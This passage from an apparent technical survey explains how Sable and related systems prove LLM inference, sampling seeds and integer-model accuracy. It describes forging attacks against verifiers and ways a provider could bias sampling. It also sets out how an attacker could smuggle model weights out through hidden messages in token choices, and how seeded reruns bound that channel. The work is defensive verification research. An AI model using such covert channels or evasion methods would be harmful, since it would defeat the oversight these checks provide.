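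Akor and colleagues propose much shorter tables for models with 4-bit weights. A 16-row table checks that each weight is an integer between −8 and 7, and a 256-row table evaluates ReLU on 8-bit inputs. Their circuit took 3.44 seconds on the same toy layer, nearly four times as long as EZKL with 128 rows, but its proof was about a tenth of the size. Unlike the tables for softmax and GELU, the 16-row table does not evaluate a function. Softmax and GELU take activations as inputs, and these still have 8 bits in this design.

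## How Sable's constraints force one rounded result

Sable, Solberg's proof system, also reads the curved functions from lookup tables. But the transformer it proves runs entirely on integers, so Sable has to divide by a power of two and round after nearly every matrix product. Division in a finite field is exact, so it can't produce the rounded value. The prover therefore computes that value outside the circuit and commits to it. The circuit then checks the committed value, which is useful only if exactly one value can pass.

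### Checking a rounded quotient

Let acc be the total from a matrix product, k the number of bits to remove and c the rounded result. Solberg rounds by adding one half and rounding down, so c is the integer for which

c ≤ (acc + 2^(k−1)) / 2^k < c + 1

Multiplying by 2^k and subtracting 2^k c removes the division:

0 ≤ acc + 2^(k−1) − 2^k c ≤ 2^k − 1

The upper limit is 2^k − 1 because every term is now an integer. The expression in the middle is the remainder, which the circuit can compute with additions and multiplications, and one lookup checks that it lies in the permitted range. For ordinary integers this is enough to determine c, because changing c by 1 changes the remainder by 2^k and pushes it out of the range.

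In a finite field, other values of c also pass. Take the field modulo 97, with acc = 10 and k = 2. The true quotient is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, and the remainder is 10 + 2 − 12 = 0. A prover that claims c = 27 gets 12 − 108 = −96, which is 1 modulo 97 and therefore within the permitted range of 0 to 3. The values 51 and 75 also pass, with remainders of 2 and 3. Since the field allows exact division by 2^k, each of the 2^k permitted remainders has exactly one c that produces it, so 2^k values of c always pass. For a 20-bit shift, that is more than a million values, of which only one is correct.

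A lookup on c removes the false solutions. If the circuit also requires c to lie between −12 and 11, where −1 stands for 96, −2 for 95 and so on, then 12 − 4c is an ordinary integer between −32 and 60. The only integers in that range equal to 0, 1, 2 or 3 modulo 97 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so c = 3 is the only solution left.

Sable does the same with its prime, p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1. For shifts of 7 bits or more, the lookup on c keeps 2^k c within 2^30 of zero. For smaller shifts, it keeps c within the 24 bits that Sable allows for activations. For each rounded value, the prover commits to one value and performs two lookups. The width of a range doesn't affect this work, because Sable's single public table of 2^26 rows lists every pair (k, u) with u below 2^k, for each k up to 24.

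The prover also cannot choose the shift k. Sable computes it from public constants of the layer and row scales that the circuit has already checked, and the prover must look up 2^k and the matching bounds for that shift.

### A normalisation that wraps around

To normalise a vector, Sable sums the squares of the vector's 8-bit entries, adds 1, and looks up the inverse square root of the total in a table. The table covers only inputs from 2^14 to 2^16 − 1, so the circuit first writes the total as a table input times an even power of two, plus a remainder. The exponent is even so that the square root of the power is also a power of two. Since the table's range spans a factor of four, exactly one even power fits each total.

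A total of 130,050 is about what 5,120 entries of typical size 5 produce. Its correct decomposition is 2^2 × 32,512 + 2, so the table input is 32,512. The circuit must also allow left shifts, because small totals need them to reach the table's range. If the prover shifts 130,050 left by 14 bits, it gets 2,130,739,200, which is p + 32,767. Modulo p this is 32,767, a valid table input, and the shift is an even number of bits, so without a further check the prover would have two acceptable normalisations of the same vector. Their table inputs are almost equal, but their powers of two differ by a factor of 2^16, so the false one would make the normalised vector 2^8 = 256 times too large.

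Solberg closes this gap with a lookup showing that the total is below 2^16 whenever the shift is to the left. Shifting left by at most 14 bits then gives a result below 2^30, which cannot wrap. An honest prover always meets this bound, because the result of an honest left shift is below 2^16, so the total before the shift must be too.

The ordinary rounding operation can also shift left when a row has a large scale. In the first 16 stretches of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, 1.7% of the rows that leave the attention and feed-forward halves needed a true left shift. The bound on c does not protect left shifts. For example, shifting 130,050 left by 14 bits should give about 2.1 billion. This is far outside the 24-bit range, so Sable's integer model is undefined and an honest prover has to abort, but a dishonest prover could have presented 32,767. Solberg found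 such cases during development with a randomised search and added a lookup that bounds acc before any left shift.

Several near misses of this kind occur because the prime p equals 127 × 2^24 + 1. This form is useful since the error-correcting code in Sable's commitment needs p − 1 to be divisible by a large power of two. But 127 is also the largest 8-bit value Sable uses, and shifting it left by 24 bits gives p − 1.

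In attention, Sable multiplies each value, of magnitude at most 127, by an unnormalised softmax weight of at most 2^10, and adds the products over all earlier positions. Over 16,384 positions, the total could be as high as 2^14 × 2^10 × 127 = p − 1 or as low as −(p − 1), and some different totals in that range are equal modulo p. Sable therefore adds the products in blocks of 4,096 positions, rounds each block's total, and then adds the rounded totals.

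To complete the softmax, Sable multiplies this sum by a reciprocal. The product can have 40 bits, too many for the field, so the circuit splits the sum x into a high part and a low part, x = 2^12 h + l, and multiplies each by the reciprocal y. It then writes ly as 2^12 t + v, with v below 2^12. The circuit must also bound the quotient t, because replacing t by t + 127 × 2^12 and v by v + 1 adds p to the right-hand side, which leaves its value in the field unchanged. The whole product is 2^12(hy + t) + v, and the circuit can ignore v because it never affects the rounded result.

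### One integer meaning, one output

Solberg proves that every relation in the whole set of constraints holds modulo p if and only if it holds for ordinary integers, and that every operation has exactly one output that satisfies its constraints.

The proof of the no-wrap property adds up the largest absolute values that the terms of each relation can take, given what the lookups enforce. Every total is below p. A number smaller than p in absolute value is 0 modulo p only if it is 0, so any relation that holds in the field also holds over the integers. Some totals come much closer to p than others.

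| Quantity | Largest size | Share of p |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 128 × 180² | 0.2% |
| Matrix product in a linear layer | 2^15 × 127² | 25% |
| Attention output, one block of 4,096 positions | 2^12 × 2^10 × 127 | 25% |
| Softmax denominator over 2^20 positions | 2^10 × 2^20 | 50% |
| All terms of the rounding check together | below 2^30.9 | about 94% |

Solberg argues for uniqueness by taking the operations in the order the model performs them. The prompt and the committed weights fix the inputs of the first operation, so only one output passes its check. That output fixes the inputs of the next operation, and so on up to the chosen token. The only values that satisfy every constraint are therefore the ones the integer model computes, so the prover cannot choose how to round.

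Both properties depend on the committed weights lying between −127 and 127, which the proof of an individual answer does not check. Anyone can confirm this for an open-weight model by recomputing the commitment, but for a closed model, the company the client distrusts computes the commitment. One range proof per model release would solve this, with one lookup for each of about 3.3 × 10^10 weights, but Solberg has not built it. The proofs of both properties are also ordinary written mathematics, and Solberg leaves a machine-checked proof of the protocol to future work.

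### The smallest scale that fits

Sable divides each row of activations by the smallest power of two that makes the row's entries fit into 8 bits. The circuit has to enforce this choice of divisor, because a prover could otherwise choose a larger one and get coarser integers that are still correctly rounded.

Suppose the largest entry of a row is 1,000. Dividing by 8 gives 125, which fits, while dividing by 4 gives 250, which doesn't. With a divisor of 16, the entry would become 63, and smaller entries would lose a bit of precision too. The rounding checks already show that the whole row fits at the claimed divisor s. To show that s/2 would be too small, the prover points to one entry a that would not fit. A positive entry fails to fit when a divided by s/2 is at least 127.5, which in whole numbers means

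4a − 255s ≥ 0

For a = 1,000 and s = 8, the left side is 4,000 − 2,040 = 1,960, so the check passes. For s = 16, it is −80. The circuit proves that a number is not negative by splitting it into two 15-bit digits, which can represent any non-negative integer below 2^30. Modulo p, −80 is 2,130,706,353, which is too large to split this way, so the check fails. Negative entries have a matching inequality, and a row that already uses the smallest permitted divisor needs no such proof.

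The prover picks the entry by committing to its position in binary, and the circuit must force each bit b to be 0 or 1 with the constraint b(1 − b) = 0. In a row of two entries, the circuit computes the selected value as (1 − b)a₀ + ba₁. If the entries are 3 and 4 and the prover could set b to 10, the result would be 13, which is not in the row.

This inequality can also wrap around. In some places Sable reduces a matrix product directly to 8 bits, with entries of up to 2^29 and divisors of up to 2^22. At the largest divisor, an entry of 0 gives −255 × 2^22, which is 1,061,158,913 modulo p. This is just under 2^30, so it splits into two 15-bit digits and looks like a positive number. For the queries and keys of Qwen3 models, which have an extra normalisation step, a prover could have claimed the largest divisor for any row, however small its entries. Solberg divides the inequality by 4 in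 these cases and uses 14-bit digits. The same false claim then fails because it gives 1,863,319,553, which is above the limit of 2^28.

### The true maximum of a row

Sable subtracts the largest attention score in a row from each score before it looks up the exponentials. The circuit has to check that M, the prover's claimed maximum, is one of the scores and that no score exceeds it.

To show that M is a score, the prover commits to the position of one key and to a copy of that key. A separate lookup argument over a table of the model's keys at that step confirms that the copy matches the key at that position. Two range lookups confirm that the position belongs to the same text and does not come after the current token. The circuit then computes M as the dot product of the query and the copied key.

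Comparing the claimed maximum M with the other scores needs no extra lookups, because the exponential table has rows only for differences M − s from 0 to 2^23 − 1, where s is a score. Suppose the scores are 5, 9 and 7. If the prover claims that 7 is the maximum, the difference for the score 9 is −2, which is p − 2 in the field and has no row. If it claims 12, the claim fails because no key produces that score, so only 9 passes. In zkLLM the prover can choose any shift that keeps the row's total within the tolerance, whereas Sable's rule fixes the shift and therefore every softmax weight.

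Similarly, in greedy decoding, the circuit checks that the chosen token's logit is at least as high as every other token's. Tokens earlier in the vocabulary than the chosen one must have strictly lower logits, so a tie always goes to the earliest tied token.

The same problem is harder in mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects the 8 highest-scoring experts out of 128 in each layer. The prover names the lowest-ranked of the 8 and commits to a yes-or-no bit for every expert. Only one set of 8 can pass the circuit's checks, which require that the bits add up to 8 and that an expert's bit is "yes" exactly when it scores higher than the named expert, or has the same score and does not come after it in the list.

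### Why one batch of lookups must stay below p

All these bounds rely on lookups, and the lookup argument also has a wrap-around problem. LogUp adds a fraction 1/(Z − a) for every value a that the prover looks up. If the prover looks up the same value p times in a field modulo p, the fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is 0. The value then disappears from the sum, whether or not the table contains it. In the field modulo 17, for example, a prover could pass the check by looking up 7 exactly 17 times in a table of the numbers 1 to 5.

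Nobody could make that many lookups in a 254-bit field. Sable's field is much smaller, and the proof for a text of 16,384 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B makes 7.2 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times p. The guarantee that every lookup is in the table therefore no longer holds, although an attacker would still need billions of copies of the same false entry. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which formalises the constraints of another proof system, places the same condition on its lookup lemma. The sums are field elements, so they can represent counts only while they do not exceed the field's characteristic, which is p here.

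Solberg splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, about half of p, so no value can occur p times within a chunk. Each chunk has its own list of how often it uses each table row. The prover must announce which lookups belong to which chunk before it learns the random point Z. The verifier combines the chunks with random coefficients, so errors in different chunks are very unlikely to cancel. A single pass over the table then covers all the chunks. The main overhead is one committed list of 2^26 counts per chunk. The 16,384-token proof has 726 chunks, and a 4,096-token proof has 103.

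### Small and large fields

Much of this work is unnecessary in a field as large as zkLLM's, which has about 254 bits and easily holds the 80-bit softmax inputs that are far too large for Sable's. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses a large field to prove GPT-2 inference, and Wang's NanoZK uses one of about 254 bits.

The quotient still needs a bound in a large field, because division by 2^k is exact in every prime field and false quotients therefore exist there too. They are so far apart that a generous bound excludes them. In the ReLU example of Sun and colleagues, the table of rounded inputs and outputs supplies this bound, because a false quotient has no row in it. Sun and colleagues also have to assume that the inputs of the exponential stay small enough not to wrap around, but a field of this size leaves ample room for them.

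Arithmetic in a 254-bit field is slower than in Sable's smaller field. A 254-bit element fills eight 32-bit words where Sable's fills one, and the standard method of multiplying two such elements takes 64 word multiplications before the reduction modulo p. Sable loses some of this advantage because its random points come from the larger extension field, where one multiplication takes 16 base-field multiplications. The extra lookups and the splitting of large products reduce the advantage further.

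Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on Qwen2.5-32B, while zkLLM took 30.2 on Llama-2-13B, 40 to 64 times as long. The choice of field explains only part of this difference. Solberg used a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and zkLLM also hides the model's weights, which Sable does not. Proof design matters too. Qu and colleagues, who did not move to a small field, report a speedup of about 185 times over ZKML, an earlier system that compiles models into general-purpose circuits.

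### Trying to forge a proof

Solberg tested the verifier with deliberately false proofs, mostly on a small two-layer model with Qwen2's structure and vectors of 256 numbers. One test corrupted every message of a valid proof in turn, and the verifier rejected each corrupted version. It also rejected a proof made with weights other than the committed ones.

Solberg deliberately built wrapped values that satisfy the field equations, because random corruption would hardly ever produce them. The verifier rejected all of them, including left shifts that wrap back into range, a row whose divisor is too large, and shifts beyond their permitted limits.

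In the normalisation test, Solberg made a proof that relied on a wrapped left shift to normalise a vector, and the verifier rejected it. The same proof passed after Solberg removed the bound on the sum of squares from both prover and verifier, so that bound is the only constraint that catches this forgery.

For the Qwen3 designs, the verifier rejected an expert weight that was off by one and a token sent to an expert the model had not selected. It also rejected query and key rows whose claimed divisor was the largest, 2^22. With the original inequality, before the division by 4, the verifier would have accepted those rows, and the forgery changed every token the small model generated.

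## Committed seeds for random sampling

Greedy decoding leaves a provider no choice of token, but many services sample instead. They divide the logits by a temperature, turn the results into probabilities with a softmax, and draw the next token at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the draw almost always gives the token with the highest logit, and higher temperatures make other tokens more likely.

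A proof of the logits alone does little to verify a sampled answer. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. A provider that always returns the third can prove that the model gave it 14% and claim that it was picked by chance. By choosing tokens this way at every position, the provider could steer a long answer towards almost anything the model could generate. The proved equation y = F(W, x, r) therefore includes the seed r.

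### From a nonce to a token in Sable

A Sable client sends a nonce with its prompt, which is a random 256-bit number meant for one use. The seed is a hash of the nonce and three other items, with ‖ meaning that the strings are joined:

r = SHA256("seed" ‖ nonce ‖ weight commitment ‖ SHA256(prompt) ‖ policy)

The policy specifies the temperature, the maximum length of the answer and the stop tokens, which mark the end of a text. A second hash function, BLAKE3, turns the seed and each token's position t into a 30-bit number u for that token. The verifier computes both hashes itself, so the circuit takes u as a public input and does not have to prove any hashing.

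The client picks the nonce, and the weight commitment has been public since the model's release. The prompt includes any system prompt that the server puts in front of the client's text. Solberg requires the client to receive this full sequence, but a server that could still change the system prompt after seeing the nonce could try harmless variants, such as an extra space, until one produced a favorable seed. The client therefore needs to know the system prompt before it sends the nonce. Even then, only whoever chose the nonce can be sure that the randomness is fair, because someone who checks the proof later cannot tell whether the client and server picked the nonce together.

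To sample a token, Sable gives each one an integer weight, read from a table:

weight = 4,096 × exp(−gap / temperature), rounded to the nearest integer

The gap is the distance between the token's logit and the highest logit, so the top token always has weight 4,096. Let Z be the sum of all the weights. The rule scales u to a whole number w between 0 and Z − 1,

w = u × Z / 2^30, rounded down

and picks the first token, in vocabulary order, at which the running total of the weights exceeds w. This method is called inverse-CDF sampling, because it looks up a random number in the cumulative distribution.

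If three tokens have weights 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, then Z is 7,168. With u 0.7 of the way through its range, w is 5,017.

| Token | Weight | Running total | Values of w that select it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 | 57.1% |
| Second | 2,048 | 6,144 | 4,096 to 6,143 | 28.6% |
| Third | 1,024 | 7,168 | 6,144 to 7,167 | 14.3% |

The answer is the second token, the only one that satisfies the constraints. Because 2^30 is not a multiple of 7,168, some values of w come from 149,797 values of u and others from 149,796, but this bias is negligible.

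The product u × Z can reach 2^60, which is too large for Sable's 31-bit field, so the circuit does long multiplication in base 1,024. In the example, u has the digits 716, 819 and 204, and Z is 7 × 1,024. Multiplying each digit by 7 and carrying gives a product with leading digits 4 and 921, which represent 4 × 1,024 + 921 = 5,017. Every step stays below 2^23, so nothing wraps around. Two more checks show that w lies in the chosen token's interval. For each sampled token, the prover commits to 21 values and makes 18 range lookups, in addition to looking up a weight for every token in the vocabulary.

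Very unlikely tokens can never be drawn under this rule. If a token is less than 1/8,192 as likely as the top one, its weight is below one half and rounds to 0, so no value of w selects it. At temperature 1, this excludes every token whose logit is more than 9.01 below the highest. A token just above the cut-off gets weight 1 instead of about 0.5, which roughly doubles its chance of being drawn.

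Each excluded token has very little probability, but there can be many of them. If 1,000 excluded tokens were each a ten-thousandth as likely as the top one, their combined probability would be a tenth of the top token's. Solberg treats the cut-off as part of the integer model's definition. Many services deliberately cut off far more, for example with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability.

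### Where an answer has to stop

If a sequence of tokens follows the sampling rule, so does every shorter sequence made by cutting off its end. A server could generate "These tablets are safe for adults but not for children", cut the answer after "adults", and prove that the shorter text follows the rule.

Solberg therefore makes a stopping rule part of the proved statement. The last token must either be a stop token or bring the answer to its maximum length, and no earlier token may be a stop token. The verifier checks this directly on the list of tokens. It also checks the policy, so the server can't lower the maximum to match a truncated answer. According to Solberg, FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does not check sampling, accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one.

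Commercial APIs often let clients stop generation at a chosen string, which may span multiple tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving responses from closed commercial models, handles this by searching the output's bytes for the first place where any stop string ends. The first implementation proves only stop tokens and length limits and excludes requests with custom stop strings. The design accepts an empty response only if the token budget was zero, a separate classifier blocked the request, or the client cancelled before the first token.

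### Refusing until the seed suits

Once a server has the nonce, it can always compute the answer before deciding whether to send it. Suppose a model recommends a certain brand in 20% of its sampled answers to a question. The server could report an error whenever the answer names another brand. A client that retries with a fresh nonce each time would get the favoured brand after five attempts on average, together with a valid proof.

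Solberg proposes two defences. Clients can count refusals per prompt, which would expose a server that refuses four times out of five, but a server that suppressed only one answer in fifty would be much harder to distinguish from an overloaded one. Alternatively, clients can release their nonces only once the server has committed to answering, which requires a way to enforce that commitment. Retrying with the same nonce also helps, because the same nonce, prompt and policy always give the same seed.

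The server could also refuse by claiming that a value had left its permitted range, which is a legitimate reason for Sable's prover to abort. If the model is open-weight, the client can check this claim by running the integer model. At temperature zero the seed doesn't affect the answer, so the server gains nothing by refusing, and it can safely reuse an old proof when a prompt is repeated.

### A hidden sampling key in FlashProve-Next

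In Sable, anyone who has the statement can recompute the random numbers. This is harmless when the weights are open, but with a closed model, anyone who knows the random numbers can learn something about the logits from each sampled token. Song therefore generates the random numbers from a secret 256-bit key. The provider commits to the key when it publishes the model, so it can't switch keys between requests.

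Each request also has two nonces. The client's nonce, of at least 128 bits, stops the provider from replaying an old response with its proof. The provider's own nonce, of 256 bits, keeps the random numbers different even if a client reuses its nonce to probe the logits.

The provider's nonce lets it cheat without leaving a trace of refusals. A provider can try many nonces in private, see which token each one selects, and send the result it prefers. This takes little computation for the first token, because the logits do not depend on the nonce. The provider computes them once and then needs about 1,000 nonces on average to get a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Song acknowledges that FlashProve-Next does not prevent this. The design targets cheats that save computation, such as serving a smaller model, and trying nonces adds computation.

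FlashProve-Next also checks only a random selection of tokens. By default, it checks 105 generation steps, which guarantees only that fewer than half of an answer's tokens break the sampling rule. Lowering that threshold to 10% requires checking 691 steps. Even at a checked step, the provider can choose between tokens so close that rounding error could change which one is selected.

Sampling with a secret key takes more computation to prove, because the circuit now has to generate the random numbers itself. Many inference engines use the Gumbel-max method, which adds random noise to every token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution and is scaled by the temperature, the method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. But it needs a random number for every token in the vocabulary.

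Song instead divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens, chooses a bucket with Gumbel noise, and then chooses a token within it by inverse CDF. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, this takes 298 hash calls per checked step.

Inverse-CDF sampling over the whole vocabulary needs only one random number, but it is sensitive to floating-point error because a small change in one token's weight shifts the boundaries of all later tokens. Song added a little noise to synthetic logits for 4,096 tokens and sampled again with the same random numbers. The sampled token stayed the same at 95% of positions with Gumbel-max, 87% with buckets and 55% with a single inverse-CDF draw. Sable can use the single draw because its integer logits are exact.

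### Rerunning the model with the same seed

A verifier that has the weights, the full prompt and the seed can check a sampled answer without a cryptographic proof. It runs the prompt and answer through the model in one pass and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. Floating-point differences cause some mismatches even in honest answers, so the verifier has to judge how serious each mismatch is.

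Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, call their version of this check Token-DiFR. For Gumbel-max sampling, the verifier adds the seeded noise to its own logits and scores the claimed token by subtracting its total from the highest total, so a matching token scores 0. Suppose two tokens have logits of 3.0 and 2.4, and the seed gives them noise of 0.2 and 0.7 at temperature 1, for totals of 3.2 and 3.1. If the provider returned the second token, it scores 0.1, which a small numerical difference could explain. A token with a total of 1.1 would score 2.1, which is much harder to explain that way.

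For inverse-CDF sampling, the score depends on how close the random number is to the claimed token's interval. In the example with weights 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, the boundary between the first two tokens is at 0.571. Honest runs on slightly different hardware could give either token for a draw of 0.57, but should always give the second for a draw of 0.7.

The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. When the provider followed the specification, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, with honest runs on two types of GPU as the baseline. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a batch from a faulty setup scores higher than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,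 and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Attention cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A stricter measure uses only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. The value for 4-bit weights then falls to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. Detection of the temperature change stays at chance level even with 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it too.

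These results depend on which differences count as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a different inference library from Hugging Face produced deviations about as large as the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of the main baseline and say users must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

Without the seed, a verifier can still measure how likely the answer's tokens are on average under the model, but a provider can manipulate this figure. Karvonen and colleagues served Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and lowered the temperature until the average matched the genuine model's. The seedless test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

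Occasional tampering is harder to detect. In another test, the sampler picked randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time, ignoring their logits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal this when the baseline included both GPU types. A score based only on the most extreme deviations detected it perfectly, but required 10,000 tokens. Token-DiFR can therefore show that a service as a whole follows its specification, but it may miss one altered token in a single answer. Sable's verifier rejects any answer that contains a wrong token.

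Seeded checks also need the provider's cooperation, because the client must be able to set the seed and know how the provider turns it into noise. Checks at temperature zero require neither. Karvonen and colleagues used such checks to audit five public services running Llama-3.1-8B. Two had scores consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three deviated more, though at least two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could defeat these audits by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

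### Seeds as a limit on hidden messages

An attacker can also use the freedom in sampling to hide data in a model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a company's inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by encoding them in the choice of tokens. The company checks its own servers by logging every prompt, answer and seed at a separate gateway and rerunning a random selection, which the attacker cannot predict, on an isolated server.

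The simplest check counts tokens that differ from the rerun. One mismatch in a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens can carry about 17 bits, so tolerating even a few mismatches from honest runs lets an attacker send some hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues instead estimate how likely each token is under the logged seed, given normal numerical noise, and flag tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

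The number of answers that pass then limits how much information the attacker can send. If two tokens are nearly tied at each of 20 positions in a long answer, and every other token is fixed, about a million answers (2^20) pass, and the attacker can send 20 bits by choosing among them.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The reported false alarm rate is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction.

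The basic guarantee holds even if the attacker's outside partner chooses the seeds, but it depends on an honest rerun server and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues prove a stronger limit when the partner does not know the seed. A company guarding its weights therefore benefits from keeping its seeds secret, whereas a Sable client must supply the nonce itself to be sure the draw was fair.

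## How much accuracy the integer model loses

A Sable proof covers the integer model that the server ran, not the floating-point original. If the conversion to integers has made the model less accurate, the client still receives a valid proof. A provider that offers these proofs therefore also has to publish how much less accurate the integer model is than the original.

### Perplexity and agreement

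Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next at N positions. Then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5, and lower perplexity is better. Agreement is the share of positions at which two models rank the same token highest. It doesn't measure which model was right, and a switch between two nearly tied tokens lowers it as much as a serious error does.

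Solberg measured both on 296,815 predictions from the WikiText-2 test set, comparing the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the BF16 original and two versions that use existing 8-bit methods. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. SmoothQuant INT8 uses 8-bit integers, after scaling down the largest activations and scaling up the corresponding weights to compensate. Solberg also tested all four versions on the 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU and the 1,319 problems of GSM8K.

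| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Perplexity | Increase over BF16 | Correct next token | Agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 5.151 | – | 62.0% | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 5.186 | 0.7% | 61.9% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| SmoothQuant INT8 | 5.231 | 1.6% | 61.7% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 5.580 | 8.3% | 60.4% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The original model assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of 19.4%, and the integer model assigns it 17.9%. The 95% interval for the integer model's rise in perplexity is 7.3% to 9.5%, and the rises for both ordinary 8-bit versions fall well outside it.

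The integer model's top token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions, but it is correct only 1.6 percentage points less often. At most of the positions where they differ, either both models are wrong or the integer model's gains and losses cancel out. Its losses on the two benchmarks are also small, at 1.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 points (about eight problems) on GSM8K. FlashProve's integer version of another model has a different top token from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of WikiText-2 text.

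An 8-bit model can lose less accuracy than this. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, found that reasoning models with 8-bit weights and activations lost at most about 1% in accuracy. Their method rounds the weights, the inputs of the weight matrices, and the stored keys and values, but leaves the queries in full precision. Sable has to round everything, including the queries, the softmax weights and the running totals between layers.

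### The Qwen3 models

Solberg repeated the comparison on two newer models, the dense Qwen3-32B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Version | Increase in perplexity | Agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sable's integer model | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
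| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable's integer model | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

A better choice of units for the queries and keys improved the perplexity figures considerably. Every attention head in Sable uses the same exponential table, so the scores must always have the same unit. That unit is the query unit times the key unit, so finer queries require coarser keys. An earlier calibration made the keys as coarse as this rule allowed, which left them using only about 2 of their 8 bits in most Qwen3 layers. Solberg now chooses the units separately for each group of heads that shares keys, to minimise rounding noise in the scores. This cut the increase in perplexity from 8.6% to 6.6% on Qwen3-32B and from 4.1% to 1.9% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points. Proving takes no longer, because only constants change. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B still uses the older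 calibration.

Both Qwen3 models lose at least as much on MMLU as Qwen2.5-32B, even though their perplexity rises less. Solberg attributes much of this to the original Qwen3 models being less confident in their answers. In a sample of every seventh question, the median gap between the logits of the best and second-best answers was 8.3 on Qwen2.5-32B, but 5.6 and 5.8 on the Qwen3 models. Conversion to integers shifted this gap by roughly 2 on all three models, and an error of that size changes more answers when the gap is narrow.

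Most of Qwen3-32B's accuracy loss on GSM8K coincides with a change in answering style. Without a chat template, the model sometimes starts with step-by-step reasoning ("Okay, let's see...") before giving a number. The integer version did this in 527 of its 1,319 answers, compared with 92 for the original. It got 89.2% of those 527 answers right, compared with 94.2% of its direct answers. If it had used the step-by-step style in only 92 answers, with the same accuracy in each style, it would have scored about 93.9%, the same as the original.

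This calculation assumes that the style lowers the success rate, but the model may instead use the style more often on harder problems. The SmoothQuant version opened 324 answers that way and still scored 94.2% overall, which is a reason for caution about the assumption.

### Making one step at a time more precise

To find which steps lose accuracy, Solberg built variants of the integer model that each make one step more precise and leave the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of the gap in log perplexity between the integer model and the BF16 original that each variant removes. A variant at 100% would match the original's perplexity, and a negative figure means the gap grew.

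| Step made more precise | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys with 12 bits instead of 8 | 37% | 21% | 145% |
| Softmax in floating point | −2% | −6% | −35% |
| SiLU with 4 more output bits | −1% | −5% | 9% |
| Up projection with 16 bits instead of 8 | 3% | 8% | −10% |
| Unrounded input to the feed-forward half | not tested | 12% | 10% |
| Unrounded input to the down projection | not tested | 57% | −16% |
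| All tested steps together | 36% | 87% | 45% |

The up and down projections are the matrices that enlarge and then shrink the vector in the feed-forward half. The last row also includes a few steps that had little effect alone, such as the attention inputs and the choice of experts.

On Qwen2.5-32B, only the queries and keys make a clear difference. Calibrating the integer model on WikiText-2 instead of Solberg's usual technical document removed 1% of the gap. The remaining 63% comes from steps that Solberg did not vary on this model, probably the 8-bit inputs to the weight matrices and the 8-bit values in attention.

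In the softmax variant, replacing the exponential and reciprocal tables with double-precision arithmetic on the same integer scores did not improve accuracy. The exponential table's entries have 10 fractional bits and are rounded to the nearest value, so a weight is off by at most 0.05% of the largest one. An error in the score affects the weights more. If rounding the query and key shifts a score by 0.1, the exponential changes by about 10%, and even an exact table would return the wrong weight.

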